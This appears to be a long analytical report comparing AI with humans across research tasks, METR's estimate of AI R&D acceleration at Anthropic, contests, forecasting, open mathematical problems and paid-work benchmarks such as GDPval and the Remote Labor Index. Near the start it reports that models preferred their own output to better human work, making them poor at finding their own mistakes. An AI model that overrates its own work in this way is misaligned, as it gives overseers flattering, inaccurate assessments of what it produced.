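Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, as Codex and Claude had preferred their own solutions in Gusev's genetics projects. An agent with that bias will be poor at finding its own mistakes, even if it checks repeatedly.

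These faults closely resemble those in the shadow evaluation, although the models are newer and the tasks are different. OpenClaw or an unlucky choice of two papers is therefore less likely to have caused them.

Even so, employees sometimes miss the standard an employer expects, so that standard is not a measured human baseline. In METR's study of code reviews, maintainers turned down 32 per cent of human solutions that their projects had already accepted. The test is best read as showing that Epoch could not yet hand over these tasks without supervision. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over the best October score suggests that this could change quickly.

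### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Agents that can't carry out a project unsupervised may still speed up the people running it. The most detailed evidence from inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

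The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
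|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers may be lower for at least two reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that the true figure could be near 1.3 or 3.

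*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. At the low end of the range, where the pace has risen to only 1.1 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to 1.08 times.

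Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted material. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the two conclusions that matter most for forecasts, the share due to AI and the lack of obvious bottlenecks.

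### Why a faster laboratory is not a crossover

METR's finding is evidence that people with AI (T) outperform people alone (H), but it doesn't measure how well AI performs alone (A).

A laboratory can speed up a great deal while AI does only part of the work. Let s be the share of researchers' time that goes to tasks AI doesn't speed up, and suppose AI makes everything else k times faster. Researchers then get through the same work faster by a factor of

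1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, their overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. They could get this speedup without any help from AI on the other half of their work, which might include choosing questions and deciding what the results mean.

The volume of code is an even less direct measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

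There is a serious argument that researchers have sped up far more than the laboratory as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both larger amounts of computing and better algorithms. Write g_c and g_a for the growth that each contributes. If total growth doubles and g_c stays the same, growth from algorithms must rise to

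2(g_c + g_a) − g_c = g_c + 2g_a

which is 2 + g_c/g_a times its old rate. That is 3 times if the two sources used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if computing contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so doubling or tripling progress with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough estimate is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, though people's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the figure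 very uncertain.

A tenfold speed-up would be stronger evidence of AI's abilities than a twofold one. By the formula above, AI would have to be doing, or greatly speeding up, at least nine tenths of the work that used to fill researchers' time. But the remaining tenth could include the decisions that make the rest worthwhile. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself* that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement when choosing goals in engineering and research.

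Kirgis and colleagues' result is compatible with METR's, because an agent that does all the engineering but gives up on good ideas too early can still be extremely useful to a researcher who knows when to overrule it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could accelerate research without mastering open-ended projects.

A laboratory could test for a crossover directly by running the kind of trial that Kulveit and colleagues propose for programming, but with whole research projects. It would give staff without AI, staff with AI, and agents alone the same deadline and computing power.

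## AI against the best humans in contests, forecasting and mathematics

Kirgis and colleagues graded AI's work against a conference's standard and Epoch AI graded it against an employer's, but no person did the same work under the same limits. Contests allow a more direct comparison because some of the strongest people in the field enter, everyone gets the same problems and time, and the rules for winning are fixed in advance. However, contests rarely equalise computing power.

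### Programming contests

At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. The system had the same five hours as the students and sent its answers to an official judge (The Decoder, 2025). According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), its first answer was right on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest, which no human team solved, on its ninth try. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, which according to Google DeepMind (2025) would have put it second.

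OpenAI's lead of one problem in 12 is small. An ICPC team is three students sharing one computer, while OpenAI had both GPT-5 and an experimental model generating solutions. The students also came from the best university teams and were not the best programmers in the world.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo admit only 12 of the world's leading competitive programmers to each division. In the heuristic division, contestants work on one optimisation problem that has no perfect answer, so they can keep raising their scores as long as they find improvements. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model there by about 9.5 per cent after ten hours, according to GovTech (2025). The model had led for most of the contest. METR found the same pattern on RE-Bench, where AI started fast and people overtook it later.

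The 2026 heuristic final ran over two days, and the organisers chose a problem meant to suit humans. They also closed submissions overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). OpenAI's system still won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed to Understanding AI, in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), that this was hard to estimate. If people can still overtake AI on problems like this one given enough time, they now need more than two days, up from under ten hours.

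Between the two finals, an agent built by Sakana AI won an ordinary four-hour AtCoder optimisation contest against 804 people. Its method beat the solution the problem setters had intended.

The algorithm division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals asks for exact solutions to mathematical problems. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved all five, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports scores of 8,300 for the AI and 4,300 for the runner-up. The 4,000-point gap equals the combined value of the two problems no person solved, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists as 1,500 and 2,500 points. The system had no internet access, but it had software that let the model use more computing power during the contest. It needed about three hours for the fourth problem. OpenAI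 sponsored the event.

#### How much the number of attempts matters

The best-documented contest result comes from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best of the nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms Xu's score.

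The system kept to the contestants' limits of two five-hour sessions, no internet and at most 50 submissions per problem, but it used a method no student could. For each problem, it wrote 200 candidate solutions, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the partial scores to write the next 200. After four such rounds, it wrote 1,000 more and submitted the ten that did best on tests it had written itself. In total, it wrote 1,800 candidates per problem to choose its 50 submissions. It ran on up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips.

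Most of the strength came from this process. On the previous year's problems, a general version of the same model scored 304 points with one solution per problem and 502 after five rounds. The first score was well below that year's gold medal threshold of 438.3, and the second was above it.

Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. After the contest, they reran a standard version of the system five times. Its scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have lost to Xu. Xu also had only one run, and told reporters that the first day had gone badly.

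The International Mathematical Olympiad can no longer show AI beating the best people, because both now reach the maximum score. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had scored 100 per cent on that month's problems, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

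### Forecasting

AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that ended in September 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before. However, in a separate comparison run by the Metaculus website that summer, ten professional forecasters finished level with the ten best AI forecasting bots.

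#### How the scoring works

Forecasters give probabilities to events such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Metaculus scores them with logarithms. If forecaster A gave the probability p_A to what then happened, and B gave it p_B, A's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance, when a rival gives it 60, gains 29 points if it happens. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses 69 points, having given the true outcome only 20 per cent when the rival gave it 40. Misplaced confidence therefore loses many more points than justified confidence gains. In a contest with many entrants, a "peer score" averages a forecaster's comparisons with all the others.

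#### Why one result is a win and the other a tie

The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), so luck can greatly affect the rankings, and someone will finish first even if the leaders are equally good. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduced an interim leaderboard on 20 August, with a bot called laertes first on 661 points and a person second on 621. Under the logarithmic rule, an entrant gains about 40 points on a rival in a single question by giving 60 per cent to the outcome that occurs when the rival gave it 40.

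At that stage bots held five of the top ten places. Had those ten entrants been equally skilled, so that chance alone settled their order, bots would have taken the top two places with probability

5/10 × 4/9 = 22 per cent

The Cup result is therefore good evidence that bots are now among the leaders, but weak evidence that they are better than the leading humans. De Neufville, who works with a company that enters bots, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

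In the other comparison, part of a series called FutureEval, Metaculus tests the median forecast of ten professionals, chosen for their past accuracy, against the median (or, for numerical questions, the average) of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. As with majority votes, a team's combined forecast is usually harder to beat than a typical member's.

In summer 2026 the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear 93.5 per cent of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a professional lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. "Statistical tie" here means that the test could not separate the teams, which does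 not show that they are equal.

It is much clearer that the bots have been catching up with the professionals than how far behind they are now. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team trailed by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of that size means that when the professionals gave the true outcome a 60 per cent chance, the bots typically gave it about 49 per cent. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and the further narrowing by summer is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

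#### Counting questions or averaging points

The winner can still depend on the statistic used. In the spring comparison, the professionals outscored the bots on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than one time in 100. But the professionals were barely ahead on points, because the bots' wins were often larger.

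A hypothetical example shows how this happens. An event has a true probability of 70 per cent, the professionals forecast 80 per cent and the bots forecast 60 per cent, so both are equally far from the truth. The professionals win the question seven times in ten and gain 29 points each time, but lose 69 points the other three times. On average, the bots come out about 0.7 points ahead.

Professionals also led the individual rankings. When Wilson ranked everyone individually for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The best people may therefore still be ahead of the best single bots, although Metaculus warns that luck matters more in individual rankings.

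Some conditions also helped the professionals. In spring they had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' views. Bots need less time, though. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and describes one agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The bots in the team were a select group, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points.

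#### A disputed third test

ForecastBench compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions are often about one-off events and need judgement, so they are a better test than questions about routine data series.

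The people in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions two years later, and acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises another objection in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts to news, whereas the company's superforecasters held steady in one such episode and were right. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and its remark that Metaculus professionals have always won "by a large margin" no longer holds for 2026. But the weakness it identifies is real, because a system with access to a good market price can score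 well by staying close to it, and that skill is useless for questions that nobody is trading on.

### Solving problems that nobody had solved

In mathematics, AI has answered questions that every human attempt had failed to answer, whereas in contests and forecasting, humans and AI can attempt the same questions at the same time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November,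 AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space, and mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the trivial cases, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal Claude model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

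#### What kind of evidence a proof is

When an AI solves an open problem, it meets the top claim on the ladder for that one task. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, h(t) was 0 for every mathematician who had tried, and A(t) is now 1. The comparison doesn't require a sample of experts, which might miss the best ones, because the whole profession was free to try the problem. A formal proof also removes the noise from grading.

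But a proof doesn't show how often an AI succeeds. An average score counts both successes and failures on a list of problems fixed in advance, whereas open problems enter the record only when someone solves them. An AI that tried 1,000 open problems and solved five would have five historic results and a success rate of 0.5 per cent. Of the seven prize problems, neither AI nor people had solved P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture or the "mass gap" part of the Yang–Mills problem by late November.

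First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that the AI models had not seen before, comes closest to measuring a success rate. In June 2026 the best model solved six, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, or "six or seven" according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Castelvecchi concludes that the models fell short of top mathematicians. That is a demanding standard if it means that some specialist could solve each problem, because it compares one AI with a different expert each time. A single mathematician might well have solved fewer than six. The result also predates the autumn's proofs by several months, so it probably understates what the newest models would score.

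OpenAI's system also had far more working time than any individual mathematician. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked on Navier–Stokes for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Mathematicians collectively have spent far longer on the problem, but no individual could do a century of work in four days. The proof shows that the system got further than the profession had, but it doesn't show what one agent could do in the time one person has.

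#### How much of the work people did

In each case, people had stated the problem and built most of the theory around it, and the models had learned from their papers. How much more people contributed varies from case to case.

The human contribution was smallest for the invariant subspace problem, where the model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. The human contribution to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents carried it out, which would be extraordinary research assistance but a weaker example of AI finding its own approach.

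Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of their own on 20 November, showing that the equations can blow up without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI, so this is a result for a human-AI team, not for AI alone. The same applies to the Riemann hypothesis, unless a record shows who contributed which steps.

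#### The elliptic curve searches

AI has helped mathematicians make fast progress in finding unusual elliptic curves, but it hasn't settled the underlying question. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions (whole numbers or fractions) are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

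The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI suits this kind of work because a program can try huge numbers of candidates and check each one. Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding a curve of record rank cannot settle this, because a curve of rank 32 proves only that any limit is at least 32. Answering the question requires a general argument, which neither people nor AI have found.

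The invariant subspace paper shows that AI can find new arguments, not only search. The elliptic curve searches, however, show that a series of new records can look like progress on a deep question but contribute little to answering it.

### Expert knowledge

Tests of specialist knowledge have no human champion for AI to beat, so their value depends on whether specialists have taken them too. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) gave virologists questions from the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. The virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, although they answered only questions matched to their own specialities and could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the full test and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

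This result was strong for its time because the test's design gave the experts every advantage of specialisation. About one virologist in 17 still did better than the AI, and correctly explaining why an experiment failed does not guarantee a working experiment. Later tests such as ABC-Bench and ABLE have agents carry out tasks instead of answering questions about them.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues (2025), is better known but much less useful for comparing AI with people, because its paper reports no human score for the exam as a whole. The exam has 2,500 questions from more than 100 subjects. The best model scored 8 per cent in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

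Whether that score beats humans depends on which humans it is compared with. A specialist who correctly answered every question in a subject that made up 3 per cent of the exam, and no others, would score 3 per cent. All the question writers together would score close to 100 per cent, falling short only because of errors in the answer key. Claude's score lies between the two, so Claude almost certainly knows more of the exam than any one person and less than the question writers do collectively. The early scores were also low by design, because the organisers kept only questions that the models of the time got wrong.

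### Results by domain

The table covers these results and adds one test of research judgement, TASTE, on which experienced people were still ahead.

| Domain | Human group | Conditions | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC programming final | Best university team | 5 hours; AI used several models | AI ahead, 12 problems to 11 | September 2025 |
| AtCoder optimisation final | 12 elite finalists | One problem over two days | AI ahead by a wide margin | 2026 |
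| AtCoder algorithm final | 12 elite finalists | 7 hours, no internet; extra computing for AI | AI ahead, 8,300 points to 4,300 | 2026 |
| IOI programming | Best of nearly 400 school students | 10 hours, 50 submissions per problem; up to 760 chips for AI | AI ahead, 535.4 to 498.27 | August 2026 |
| IMO mathematics | Seven perfect scorers out of 666 | Same problems | Tie at 100% | July 2026 |
| Forecasting, Metaculus Cup | Open field | About 50 questions, individual ranking | AI first and second | September 2026 |
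| Forecasting, teams | 10 professionals | Combined forecasts against the 10 best bots | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, a statistical tie | Summer 2026 |
| Forecasting, individuals | The same 10 professionals | Ranked individually with the bots | Humans ahead, with the top four places | Summer 2026 |
| First Proof mathematics | Top mathematicians | Ten unseen research-level problems | Humans ahead; best AI solved 6 or 7 | June 2026 |
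| Famous open problems | All mathematicians to date | No common limit on time or computing | AI solved some, with varying human help; others remain open | September to December 2026 |
| Virology questions | Virologists in their own speciality | Internet allowed for people | AI ahead, 43.8% to 22.1% | April 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None measured | AI used tools | AI scored 74.2%; no human comparison | November 2026 |
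| Judging AI safety proposals | Experienced researchers | 92 pairs, close calls removed | Humans ahead, an estimated 77% to 60% | 2026 |

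## Paid professional work

Contest problems and famous conjectures are a tiny part of the thinking people do for a living, so the claim that AI beats humans at most cognitive tasks also needs testing on ordinary paid work. Two large tests of such work have produced very different results. By early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten experienced professionals in 71 per cent of comparisons on GDPval, but it had completed only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

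### GDPval

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. From each sector, it includes the five or so mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as computer-based if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

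Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, any files needed, and a finished piece of work by a human expert. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote in Excel. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human expert's on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. They spent more than an hour on each comparison. They did not know which work was the AI's, but could sometimes guess because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

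When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, according to the Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher.

These scores count a tie as a success for the AI, so an AI as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent if any comparisons were tied. If two equally good professionals tied 20 per cent of the time, each would win 40 per cent of comparisons and score 60 per cent. The table shows how much the treatment of ties affects the scores.

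| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score if ties count fully | Score if ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% |

Both models won far more often than they lost, so they were ahead of the professionals by any reasonable rule. Their true lead may be larger, because graders are inconsistent. In the original study, two graders agreed 71 per cent of the time, which by the earlier formula for noisy graders would make each right about 82 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro won 70 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, so its work would actually be better in about 80 per cent of them. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the graders had no bias towards the AI's style and were as consistent when grading the newer model's work.

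GDPval is therefore good evidence of a crossover on well-defined office tasks. But the AI had to beat only one experienced professional's work on each task, not the best work anyone in the occupation could produce.

### What a complete request leaves out

Every GDPval request contains the information needed to do the task, and the AI gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. At work, finding out what the client wants and where the figures are kept can take up much of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of vaguer requests by cutting them to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

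Someone also has to check the AI's work. Suppose an expert reviews what the AI produces and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If M is the AI's working time, R the review time, H the time an expert needs to do the task and w the chance that the AI's work is good enough, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

On the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and its work beat the expert's 39 per cent of the time, so T is

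4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of the time, would have slowed the expert down.

GPT-5 saves the expert 44 minutes per task. That saving would disappear if writing a complete request for GPT-5 took the expert 44 minutes longer than explaining the task to a colleague. Even an AI whose work was always good enough would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, unless the expert could check the work more quickly or skip some of the checks. The calculation is slightly biased against AI because it assumes that nobody reviews human work and that an expert who rejects the AI's version can't reuse any of it.

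### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from work clients had already paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, including a few dozen from other sources. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. On average, the projects took the freelancers 29 hours and cost $633, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

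Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. They judge whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the work they had ordered. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Nearly half of the AI's submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. In one case, the client had asked for eight minutes of video and received eight seconds.

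The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but that doesn't show how well they judged the work. If two evaluators had each passed 3 per cent of projects at random, they would have agreed 94 per cent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), because both would have rejected almost everything. Agreement will be more informative as AI passes more projects, though Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

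By July 2026 the best rate had risen to about 16 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1 per cent because evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Models released since, such as Claude Fable 5.2, would probably do better.

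Part of the increase came from a better set-up. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. They now have up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. But Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is less likely to come from the set-up, since both used the same scaffold.

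The researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The problem was visible only in the 3D file, and AI judges are still poor at using 3D software.

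### Why the two tests disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and graphic design |
| AI succeeds if | A professional thinks its work is better or equally good | Most evaluators think it is as good and that a client would accept it |
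| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

Length alone probably explains little of the gap, even though the freelance projects are four times as long as GDPval's tasks. On GDPval, the 2025 models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but in the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall on projects that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

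A freelance project may also include several pieces of work, and the client needs all of them. The chance of failure then grows with each piece, as it does in research projects. An AI that produces an acceptable piece 74 per cent of the time would complete only 16 per cent of projects with six independent pieces (0.74⁶). However, if this were the main reason for the gap, longer projects would probably fail more often, since they tend to have more pieces.

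File type seems to matter most. At launch, AI succeeded mainly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. It often failed when it had to inspect and correct something visual or interactive, as in architecture and game design. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents also had to use weaker alternatives to some tools that human designers use, because Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the Linux desktop the agents were given.

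The difference in pass marks probably widens the gap. Both tests let the AI succeed by equalling the human, but a GDPval grader can prefer a report with excellent analysis despite one ugly chart. Under the other test's standard, an excellent eight-second video fails if the client ordered eight minutes, because the client can't use it. Researchers could measure this effect by having the same graders apply both standards to the same work.

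Neither score measures the share of all cognitive work that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index covers only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening in a web browser. This favours multimedia projects and leaves out back-end programming, which may well suit AI better. GDPval covers only occupations that people do mostly on computers, and more than half of its tasks are based on research. People can cite GDPval for the claim if they take "most cognitive tasks" to mean most office documents, or the Remote Labor Index against it if they include design and video work.

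### Lawyers, bankers and consultants

An overall score is also a poor guide to AI's performance in any one profession. GDPval's published results are based on five tasks per occupation. If AI were better than people at exactly half of an occupation's tasks, it would still be better at four or more of five randomly chosen tasks about 19 per cent of the time.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests AI agents in more depth on corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. One legal task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The agent has to find the relevant documents in a collection that also contains files about an unrelated client and laws from outside the EU. This resembles office work more than GDPval does, because GDPval provides only the files needed for each request.

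By February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 30 per cent. An AI judge marks the answers against a list of required facts, and there is no score for practising professionals, so the result doesn't show that lawyers or bankers were ahead of the model. The professionals who wrote the tasks also revised them with AI's help to make them harder for models. Changes in the score can show that models are improving, but showing that AI had overtaken lawyers would require lawyers to do the same tasks with the same files and marking.

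### Tasks set by OpenAI's employees

AI companies can also test their models on work their own staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, examines how coding agents perform in the company's research. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models did less well on tasks set by employees than on METR's original suite of software tasks, which are easier to check.

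EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate at least doubled in seven months for both lengths of task. It also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

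On METR's suite, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded at about half of 12-hour tasks in February. Naam argues that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind forecasts based on METR's results, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents could do reliably rose much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

One explanation is that real work is messier, since employees may leave out background they take for granted and success is often harder to define. Another is that the two sets of hours may not measure the same thing. METR times outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small experiment. If OpenAI's estimates describe employees who know the code well, a three-hour task at OpenAI could take a contractor between 15 and 54 hours, which alone could account for much of the gap.

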